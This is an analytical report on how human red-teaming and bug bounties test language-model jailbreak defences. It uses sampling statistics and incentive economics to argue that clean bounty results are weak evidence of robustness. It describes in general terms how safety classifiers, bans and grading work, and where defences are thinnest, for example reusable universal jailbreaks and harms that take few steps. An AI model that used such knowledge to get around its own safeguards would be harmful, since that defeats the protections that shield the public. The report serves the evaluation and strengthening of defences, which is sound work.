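# Limits of human red-teaming as a test of jailbreak defences

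## Jailbreak defences and how people are paid to test them

In human red-teaming, people test a system's safeguards by trying to defeat them. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, use it to learn whether a user could get a model to help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, for example. Much of this work runs through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. When a campaign ends without a serious break, the developer usually publishes how much effort went into it and says that it found nothing. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said that an external bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", ITPro reported.

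Failing to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing does not show that none exists, that an attacker would need more than 1,000 hours to find one, or that the testers got nothing harmful out of the model. The hours are a sum over many people. If a hundred testers work ten hours each, none of them comes close to the time needed for an attack that takes one skilled person a month. The testers may also have found any number of narrower jailbreaks that do not count as universal. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is open to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

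### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that the safeguards block only out of caution, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

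Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They worry about a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process, especially one that leads to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Such a person cannot check the science, so the answers have to be reliable. Because the process has many steps, the person also needs detailed help with nearly all of them.

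A simple model shows why breadth matters so much. Suppose a process has N steps and the attacker has an independent probability p of getting a correct answer to each. The chance of a complete set of correct answers is then p^N. With 20 steps, that is about 12% if p = 0.9 and about one in a million if p = 0.5. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that also allows for partial answers, and they call it illustrative. The independence assumption is weak, because a method that works on nine questions will often work on the tenth. A missing step may also be in a textbook. Still, partial access is less useful when the process is longer.

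The argument is much weaker where harm takes few steps. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an argument that a hypothetical assistant is safe enough to release, but they concede that it is hard to make for harms that need only a handful of requests. Some cybersecurity harms are of this kind. Under a draft severity scale from Anthropic, raters may give a higher rating to even a narrow, unreliable technique if one of its outputs is bad enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

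Definitions of "universal" also differ. For Clymer and colleagues, the attack must turn any question into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access would give. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests on a given model. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions on a list, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's later defences, required answers to all eight of its questions at the same level of detail.

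That last kind of bar favours the developer. An attack that fully answers seven of eight dangerous questions would ordinarily be said to cover the vast majority of them, but a campaign with this rule can still end with "no universal jailbreak". Cunningham and colleagues count such attacks separately as high-risk vulnerabilities (more than five of the eight questions), so readers need both figures.

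### The layers of defence

The oldest layer of defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues cite government testing from 2024 that found existing models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks despite this training. Several developers have since added safeguard classifiers, which block harmful exchanges. A safeguard classifier is either a separate model or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Some classifiers examine the user's prompt, while others score the answer as the model produces it and cut it off once the score passes a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues designed their classifiers to assess the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question. To save money, they run a very cheap probe on every exchange and use a larger classifier only on the suspicious ones.

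A stricter threshold for blocking requests stops more attacks but also turns away more people with harmless questions. Anthropic says its Fable 5 classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". A developer could make almost any system look robust by letting it refuse enough requests, so a red-teaming result means little without the refusal rate of the system tested.

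Other defences work more slowly than classifiers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A person reviews the worst incidents and reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for new versions of the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attacks afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but an attack must get through all of them to succeed.

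Bounties mostly test the front layers of defence. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues advise leaving bans out of the main test. Evaluators instead tell testers when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty to their score. A second team estimates the size of that penalty by trying to get round the identity checks. Without a correction like this, a campaign's results will tend to understate the difficulty of an attack after release, at least for attackers whom the monitoring would notice.

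### A bounty from application to payout

Anthropic has run its classifier bounties through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. The bounties follow the pattern of the first, starting with a public announcement and an application form. Applicants state their experience with jailbreaks and answer some open questions. In the first campaign, a language model graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the high scorers.

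Accepted testers get access to the guarded model, sometimes before its release, and may also get information about the system. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to the testers, giving them grey-box access, in which testers have some inside information or privileges that ordinary users lack. Clymer and colleagues recommend giving testers at least as much access and information as a novice attacker will have, because the developer wants an upper bound on what such attackers can do.

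Each tester then gets the same list of target questions. Ideally these would be questions a real attacker needs answered, but a developer can't safely send dangerous questions to hundreds of strangers, so the list uses safe stand-ins. Clymer and colleagues point out that the answers to these stand-ins may be on the internet, in which case the tester knows what a correct answer looks like and a real novice would not.

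The tester looks for one method that works on the whole list and files a report with the model's answers. If the answers are disguised, the report includes a plain version. It must also include the message identifiers, so that staff can find the originals in the logs and confirm that the exchange took place.

Graders compare a tester's answers with an unguarded baseline, the answers of a comparable model without safeguards. In the procedure that Sharma and colleagues devised, the unguarded model answers each target question several times, and a language model compiles a rubric of the items of information that recur across those answers, such as a material, a temperature or a piece of equipment. Graders count how many rubric items the tester's answer contains and compare this score with the average score of the unguarded answers. If the unguarded answers contain ten of twelve items on average,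 an answer with five has half the detail.

The method is practical to use on every submission, but it is crude because it counts items without testing whether someone could follow the answer and succeed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics had trouble telling harmless background knowledge from usable instructions, and that errors could occur in both directions.

An answer earned money if it reached the payout threshold, which in this campaign was half the baseline score. The bounty was up to $15,000 per report, in proportion to the number of questions answered. For most of the campaign, testers who fell short could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more. In a later programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

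The headline number of testing hours is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short blocks and counted a tester as active in every block with at least one query. They chose the block length so that the totals fit testers' own reports of their hours, and they warn that this may overstate the effort. The estimate also counts a newcomer's hour the same as a full-time bounty hunter's. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a discovery rate, the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand queries, partly because systems receive different amounts of effort.

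### Who does the testing

Bounty participants are screened volunteers who earn nothing unless they succeed. Public competitions are less selective. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week in February 2025 when the company put a guarded model online and let anyone try to jailbreak it. Participants faced eight levels of questions, and an automatic grader judged their attempts as they played. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Such prizes reward speed and give people little reason to continue once someone else has won. The UK AI Security Institute has also used a public competition, held with the company Gray Swan, as a source of human attacks on many models at once.

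Contracted and government experts work under different terms. The contractors in Clymer and colleagues' example get a flat wage plus a bonus for breaking the defences, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. They should own no shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a release. The UK institute's staff act as attackers by agreement with the companies and continue until they have a strong universal jailbreak, so that they can report how many hours it took. For many purposes, that number is more useful than the number of hours testers spent without finding a jailbreak.

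Automated attackers are programs, often language models themselves, that write and refine attempts with little human help. Sharma and colleagues used one to produce training data, giving descriptions of known techniques to a model without safeguards and asking it for new attacks. The effort of such attackers is better measured in queries and computing cost than in hours. Human and automated testing also overlap. Some participants in the first bounty used other language models to help them, and when Sharma and colleagues estimated hours, they ran a separate check that excluded queries sent too fast for a person to have typed.

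### From the test to real attackers

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. Their participants were only a subset of potential adversaries. Testers were paid once they got half the detail, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. New attack strategies will also appear.

The attacker population is everyone who might attack the deployed system, whether or not they would join a bounty, and a cohort that the organisers screened for ethics is not a random sample of it. Clymer and colleagues argue that the test is still conservative if the individual testers are more competent than the novices they stand in for. That seems right for a novice who works alone, but novices can also use attacks that other people find. As Clymer and colleagues note, a much larger pool of people starts searching after release, many with no harmful purpose, and some of them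 may share what they find. Safety then depends on how the system holds up against the best attacker in the population, and it is much harder to argue that a bounty has recruited someone as good.

Paid testers and criminals have different incentives. A tester whose answers have all reached the payout threshold has no financial reason to improve them, while a criminal wants something that works and may value it at far more than the bounty. At the launch of Fable 5, SecurityWeek quoted Anthropic as saying that it expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get round its safeguards. However, test conditions can also make an attacker's task easier than it would be in reality. Anthropic pointed out that the automatic grader in its 2025 demo showed participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to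 find out.

The largest of these gaps is in effort. A campaign runs for weeks or months, while a model may stay in use for much longer, and Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in every 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break a model, that would come to 2,000 hours, about twice the figure in the launch claim. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because most of those hours would be less productive than a practised tester's, and bans and patches would slow serious attempts. Still, even a large test can involve much less effort than users put into breaking the model after release.

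Even a campaign with ideal testers, generous pay and unlimited time couldn't establish whether a defence will hold against later techniques, because testers can only try attacks they know or can invent at the time. In 2025 Anthropic warned that new methods might defeat its classifiers and advised using other defences alongside them. Clymer and colleagues propose testing for as long as the model is available. In their proposal, a red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after release, monitors social media and black markets for them, and has a budget to buy them. The developer commits to correcting the deployment within a month of a warning that risk will pass an agreed limit. It then has to show that it would notice a new attack and that a month is fast enough to respond, but it no longer has to claim that nobody will find one.

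## Sampling theory: what a limited group of attackers can show

When no one in a group of testers breaks a defence, the developer still has to estimate how common successful attackers could be. Surgeons face the same problem with a new operation that has not yet killed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out that after n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The same formula works for a red-teaming campaign if the testers are a random sample of the attackers the developer is worried about. They almost never are, so the formula needs a lot of correction, some of which isn't possible.

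### No successes among n testers

If a share p of all attackers could break a defence in the time a tester gets, and the organisers choose n testers at random from all attackers, each tester fails with probability 1 − p and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. When all n do fail, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that result had a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for n above about 30 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

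In the first bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, none of the estimated 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. For n = 183, the upper limit on the success rate is 1.6%, so up to about 160 out of 10,000 comparable attackers might have succeeded. This calculation is original to this report, as are the later ones that use invented numbers or totals from Sharma and colleagues.

The limit is not an estimate of the true share, which may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when a further prediction is based on them, as the figure of 160 is. The paper recommends starting from an explicit prior belief about p, based on whatever is known, and reporting the full probability distribution for p after updating on the data. Assuming no prior knowledge still requires choosing a prior, because two standard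 ways of expressing ignorance give different results. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the average after updating is 1/185, or about 0.5%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 0.3%.

A clean result also becomes less informative as capable attackers become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for AI safety tests in general. If 1% of attackers could break the defence, 183 random testers would all fail 16% of the time. If only 0.1% could, they would all fail 83% of the time. That is about five times as likely, so a clean result is useful evidence for distinguishing the two cases. But if the share were 0.01%, they would all fail 98% of the time, so the same result hardly helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Among a million attackers, that is the difference between 1,000 people who could succeed and 100.

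These calculations treat the testers as independent, but testers who share ideas tend to fail together. To correct for this, Kaur suggests dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. This is a standard correction, which Kaur calls a first-order approximation. If the 183 testers had worked in groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would have been equivalent to about 96 independent testers, and the limit would rise to 3.1%.

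Counting queries as trials is worse than counting people, because an attacker may base each query on the response to the last. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred queries this way has made one trial. If the testers pool everything they learn, the whole campaign is a single trial, and for n = 1 the formula gives a limit of 95%, which is too high to be useful.

Even so, a single failed campaign can be good evidence for a defence if the campaign would normally break a weak one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of bad defences and 10% of good ones, so its failure multiplies the odds that the defence is good by nine. If it also broke 85% of good defences, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Developers could measure how often a campaign breaks bad defences by giving the same testers a system with a known weakness, but according to Kaur almost none report this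 rate.

### Hours and the constant-rate model

Developers report hours more often than the number of attackers, and a corresponding formula applies to hours. If attackers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/T. The first bounty took an estimated 4,720 hours, so the upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. Ten people working forty-hour weeks would reach 1,570 hours in about four weeks. A small fraction of a widely used model's users might spend 2,000 hours in total, which at that rate would give them a 72% chance of finding at least one.

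The formula assumes that an hour of red-teaming is equally likely to succeed whoever does it and whatever anyone has already tried.

Evidence from ordinary computer security only partly supports the assumption of a constant rate of breaches. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and when those run out, have to invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant rate predicts. Jonsson and Olovsson expected successes to be much rarer in the other two phases. Standard methods don't break a good jailbreak defence, so testers have to invent new ones, and the evidence for a constant rate is weakest in that phase.

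*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. These totals combine many people's attacks, and a stable mix of strong and weak attackers would give a straight line even if no individual attacker had a constant success rate. Competitors could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, so many of the successes may be repeats, which are different from finding the first way through an unbroken defence.

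A model in which every attacker succeeds at the same constant rate fits the records of individuals badly. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with the security-training company Hack The Box, in which entrants tried to trick AI systems into leaking data or giving wrong outputs. Among the 217 entrants who solved at least one task, the median time from first opening a task to first solving one was 0.32 hours. Under the model, three-quarters of them would have solved one within 0.64 hours and practically nobody would have needed six. Instead, it took 1.21 hours for three-quarters to do so, and 23 entrants needed more than six. These are clock times, so some of the longer ones will include a night's sleep, but the obvious explanation for much of the spread is that some entrants were far better than others.

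### Attackers of unequal skill

Suppose instead that 0.5% of attackers could break a defence and the rest never could. A random sample of 183 attackers would have a 40% chance of including none who could break it. A population of 10,000 would contain about 50 who could.

A group that includes a capable tester can still find nothing if that person has too little time. Suppose each capable attacker finds a universal jailbreak every 40 hours on average. Testers in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each. In that time, a capable tester would have a 48% chance of success, and about 65% of random cohorts would find nothing. Averaged over all testers, capable or not, the rate would be one jailbreak per 8,000 hours. A developer who used that figure as the time needed for an attack would overestimate it 200-fold for the only people able to carry one out.

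In this model, the strength of the evidence from a given number of hours depends on how many testers share them. Doubling the hours of each of the 183 testers would cut the chance of a false all-clear from 65% to 51%, while doubling the number of testers would cut it to 42%. Doubling each tester's hours would be the better choice if a jailbreak needed, say, 100 hours of preparation by one person.

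Medical researchers also face this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A tester who gives up after a weekend can miss jailbreaks that take longer to find, just as a trial can miss a slow side effect in a patient who leaves early.

The HackerOne contest suggests that attackers' skill is very uneven. Of its 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks and 72 solved them all. Nearly every active entrant solved the easiest task. The last task was solved by 73 of the 124 entrants who solved ten or more tasks (the stronger group), but by only 1 of the other 93 (the weaker group). This grouping is slightly circular because the last task counts towards the ten, but only one entrant would leave the stronger group without it. If ten people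 were picked at random from the weaker group, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them had solved the last task. For ten from the stronger group, that chance would be close to zero. Persistence explains part of the difference, since about half of the weaker group never opened the last task.

Larger competitions suggest the same, though their totals can hide it. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a success rate of 3.4%, or about 31 successes per participant. These averages don't show whether a few people achieved most of the successes. In the 2026 competition, contributions were so concentrated that the organisers warned of a few skilled participants having a disproportionate influence on the results.

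All of these contests used targets that people could break, and most of the tasks were much easier than getting detailed weapons information past a dedicated classifier. I expect a harder target would increase the concentration, but the contests didn't test that.

### Who joins a bounty

Bounties don't recruit attackers at random. Nearly all the testers Anthropic invited to its first campaign had seen an announcement on the company's website, and only six came by other routes. Applicants also had to pass a screening. Someone who already has a working jailbreak and intends to use or sell it has little reason to apply.

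Self-selection can bias the result in either direction. If the capable 0.5% are a tenth as likely to join as everyone else, a cohort of 183 will contain none of them 91% of the time, against 40% with random recruitment. If they are five times as likely to join, because bounties attract people who are good at jailbreaking, it will contain none of them 1% of the time. So the same clean result could be very weak or very strong evidence, depending on how much more or less likely capable attackers are to join, which the campaign can't measure.

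Pollsters correct for uneven recruitment by weighting. If young people are half as likely as others to answer a survey, the pollster counts each young respondent twice. Each person gets a weight of 1/r, where r is the chance of recruiting someone of that type. The method needs a reasonable estimate of r. It fails when r is zero, because there is nobody of that type to weight, and recruiting ten times as many testers from the same source would not help.

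Kaur argues more generally that harm may be concentrated in a region that the test almost never samples but that comes up often in real use. A test that finds no harm therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test to real use. For a bounty, the link might be an argument that the people it excludes are no better at jailbreaking than the people it recruits. That is a judgement about attackers, and the formula for zero successes provides no evidence for it.

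There is little information about the testers. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it part-time or as a hobby, or hunted bug bounties full-time. Most of the people they invited had jailbreaking experience, and a fair number were full-time bug bounty hunters. The cohort also included academics and professional red-teaming contractors. This is some evidence that the testers were better than the average attacker, although the applicants described their own experience to a company they wanted to work with.

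Participants' scientific training, languages and reasons for applying also matter, as well as their experience with jailbreaking. A trained chemist, for example, can tell a usable answer from a merely plausible one, and someone who works in another language may notice weaknesses that English speakers miss. Experience levels don't show these differences. Breaking down the cohort by all three would not make the sample random, but it would let readers see which kinds of attacker were missing altogether.

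### Techniques that nobody has used yet

A cohort can also leave some techniques untried. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next successful attack will use a new technique. If s techniques appear exactly once each among n successful attacks, that probability is about s/n.

Suppose testers get past a defence 40 times. Four techniques account for 34 of the successes, and the other six each use a technique that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next success will use a new technique is therefore 6/40, or about 15%.

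A technique with probability p_i turns up exactly once in n successes with probability n·p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all techniques and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). This equals the expected total probability of the techniques still unseen after n − 1 successes. The estimate is therefore slightly high on average, because one more success can only reduce what remains unseen. It requires no assumption about how many techniques exist, but the successes must be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

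With small samples the error can be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at a little over 0.6/n, which for 40 successes means a typical error of about 12 percentage points on an estimate of 15%. The estimate's upward bias also gives little protection in a single campaign. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the ratio as a conservative figure for deciding when to release software. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate was too high on average, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

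The estimate also depends on what counts as one technique. Counting four of the six rare techniques in the example as variants of a common one would lower it from 15% to 5%. There is no natural unit for counting techniques. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) found 2,521 distinct attack groups in the research literature, but only 401 non-empty categories when it sorted the same literature into its own taxonomy.

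Bounty reports are poor data for this purpose. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas need to know how many users encountered each defect, and they point out that people report most defects only once, however many users encounter them. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a technique would likewise make common techniques look rare. The method also can't be applied to universal jailbreaks if a campaign finds none. Its organisers could apply it to narrower breaks, but would then learn only how likely the next narrow break is to be new.

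*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) shows how to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash when software testing has found none. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs, on an image-processing library. It never caused a crash, so Böhme counted the paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was about 8 in 10 million. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than the chance that it takes a new path.

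Organisers of a bounty could try something similar by classifying every attempt, including the failures. It would work less well because language models respond unpredictably, so an approach that has failed many times may still succeed. Böhme's guarantee also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The equivalent for a bounty would cover only what its own testers might try next, so it would still depend on whom the organisers recruited.

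Adaptation can throw off predictions even when the attacker is a machine. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It had actually covered 83.3%, because it builds on its earlier finds and had suddenly reached new parts of the program. People build on earlier finds much more than fuzzers do, and a single new idea can lead to a whole family of jailbreaks.

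### Forecasting from near misses

Failed attempts provide more information than a count of zero successes. A language model's answers vary, so a query that the model refuses nearly every time may still work once in ten thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given harmful output. They measure this probability for a modest number of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number.

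Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast uses an assumption from extreme value theory under which the negative logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the best query in 100 works about 6 times in a million and the best in 1,000 about 120 times in a million. The negative natural logarithms are 12 and 9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n give 6.75 and then 5.06, so the best query in 100,000 should work about 6 times in a thousand. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no successes. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

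They tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries that a language model wrote. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how well the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ones. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific output. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the best query would work more than half the time.

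Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adjust their queries in response to the model's answers. Skilled human attackers do adjust their queries in this way. The method can forecast what happens when people make many more attempts of the kinds already tested, but not what happens when they try a kind that was missing from the test.

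One could still try this method on people, by scoring each tester's best attempt and extrapolating from the top ten. Going from 183 testers to 10,000 attackers is about a 55-fold extrapolation, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested for queries. But ten scores are few to fit a curve to, and if some of those testers shared ideas, the effective number is even smaller. Testers also have little reason to go beyond the payout threshold, so the top scores, which the forecast depends on, will tend to bunch there.

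## Economic theory: how payment rules decide when attackers stop

A tester with a working jailbreak must decide whether to improve it, and a tester without one must decide whether to keep looking. If they work for money, both will compare what they could still earn with what their time is worth elsewhere. A campaign's results therefore depend on its payment rules as well as on the defence.

### When a tester stops

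Suppose a tester could earn $100 an hour doing other work. Another hour of testing then makes financial sense only if it raises the expected payment by more than $100. Now suppose the developer pays a fixed $15,000 for any attack that recovers at least half the detail of an unguarded baseline. A tester whose attack recovers 55% may see how to reach 90% with another 20 hours of work. That work would cost the tester $2,000 in lost earnings and bring no extra payment, so the tester reports the 55% attack and stops. The developer's records then look the same as if the tester could have gone no further.

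Bonuses for stronger answers would keep the tester working, though only up to the level at which the bonuses end.

Testers with no qualifying attack stop for a different reason. They don't know whether the defence has a weakness they can find, and every failed hour makes them less hopeful. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, model contests in which nobody knows at the start whether the goal is achievable. For a contestant without rivals, their condition for continuing comes down to

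pλW > c

where p is the contestant's current belief that the goal is achievable, λ is the chance of success in the next period if it is, W is the prize and c is the cost of working for that period.

If a capable tester would find a weakness in 40 hours on average, λ is 1/40 per hour. With a $15,000 prize, an hour of work is worth $375 to someone who is sure the weakness exists. If the tester's time costs $100 an hour, the tester should quit when p drops below 100/375, or about 27%. A tester whose initial p is 50% reaches that point after about 40 hours without success. If the weakness does exist, there is a 36% chance that the tester has missed it by then. Doubling the prize would keep the tester going for about 75 hours and cut that chance to 15%. With the original $15,000 prize, a tester whose initial p is 25% would never begin, because the first hour is worth only $94.

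Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare likewise warn in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests* that people may abandon a contest with a feasible goal because they are unsure whether it is feasible. A clean result can therefore make the next clean result more likely, because testers who read that thousands of hours of work found nothing will start with a lower p, and so give up sooner or stay away.

### Who takes part

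Some approaches need a lot of preparation before the tester knows whether they work. If the preparation takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, the attempt costs $10,000, and the tester needs a two-in-three chance of winning a $15,000 prize to break even. Few people would expect such good odds against a defence that its developer believes is strong.

| Hours needed | Value of an hour | Cost of the attempt | Chance of success needed for a $15,000 prize |
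|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $1,000 | 7% |
| 100 | $20 | $2,000 | 13% |
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | 67% |
| 200 | $100 | $20,000 | Not worth it even if certain |

The prize favours cheap attempts. A 10-hour attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth making because it costs $1,000 and has an expected payment of $1,500. A 100-hour attempt with a 60% chance is six times as likely to expose the weakness, but it isn't worth making because it costs $10,000 and has an expected payment of only $9,000.

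The prize also favours people who give up little income to take part. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, report that the vast majority of researchers in software bounties work part time, that 27% are full-time students, and that the median payment is $800 per bounty. Part-timers and students may be excellent testers, but an experienced chemist or security consultant gives up more income to take part. Where more skilled people earn more, a modest prize will therefore tend to keep out the best testers. An hourly wage, which some contractors get alongside a bonus, removes this barrier.

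Having to learn how a system works is another barrier to entry for testers. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that they only have to do this once and can use what they learn to make later finds. Ozment therefore recommends high rewards at the start, to draw people in, and a commitment to keep the programme open for a minimum time or until it has paid out a minimum sum. Testers have little reason to learn a system for a short campaign with an uncertain future.

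Some rewards are now much larger. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. With that reward, the $10,000 attempt would need only a 6% chance of success to break even.

### Reading security from a price

If testers respond to money, the size of an unclaimed prize might measure how secure a system is. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a vulnerability. A company would offer a reward for every new vulnerability and fix each one until the reports stopped. It could then claim that the cost to break was at least as high as the reward, since anyone who believed they could find a vulnerability for less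 would have done so. The security company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys.

The price a company pays for a working exploit is an upper limit on the cost of breaking its defence. If a tester sells an exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price. Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay. Testers who hold out for more risk somebody else claiming the reward first.

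Ozment thought the idea important but noted that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also face risks and transaction costs. The company will also not learn of vulnerabilities that sell for more on the black market, or that their finders would rather exploit.

The stopping model implies a further problem for jailbreaks, because Schechter's argument covers people who believe they can succeed for less than the reward, but not people who could succeed and doubt it. In the example above, the weakness would cost a capable tester $4,000 on average to find, yet that tester misses it 36% of the time, and a more pessimistic one never looks. A $15,000 prize can therefore go unclaimed when the cost to break is about a quarter of that. Three such testers working independently would all miss the weakness only 5% of the time, so the lower limit on the cost to break becomes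 more reliable as the number of capable testers grows, but the developer doesn't know how many there are.

The upper limit is more reliable because it requires only one seller. In Clymer and colleagues' example, novice attackers have less than $30,000 each, and the developer buys a jailbreak whenever its black-market price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend.

Even an accurate estimate of what it costs to break a system can mislead if the attack can be reused. Schechter wrote that a system costing $1,000 to break might safely protect $100 from someone seeking financial gain, but added in a footnote that this assumes the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker can reuse and share a universal jailbreak, so the cost per use may be tiny.

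### Evidence from software bounties

Google's bounty programme for software vulnerabilities offers the best evidence on what happens when rewards change. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for vulnerabilities in its most sensitive domains from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. After the change, reports in the top tier rose by three a month on average, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same showed no significant change.

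Wang and colleagues also estimated elasticities, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities divided by the percentage change in the average payment. The elasticity was 7.2 for the top tier, but the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32 because there were so few reports. It was 1.3 for reports of exceptional quality and 0.24 for all vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

The before-and-after comparison can't fully rule out other changes in those months. But the most likely explanation is that many of these vulnerabilities could have been found before July 2024 but weren't worth the time at the rewards then on offer. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional researchers may always have been able to find them. If so, the low number of top-tier reports in early 2024 partly reflected how much Google paid, rather than how secure its products were.

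The increase came from existing participants, who turned to more valuable targets, and from newcomers. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were far more productive than earlier newcomers had been. This is roughly what the participation model predicts, since a higher prize matters most to people with good alternatives. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled or simply worked harder.

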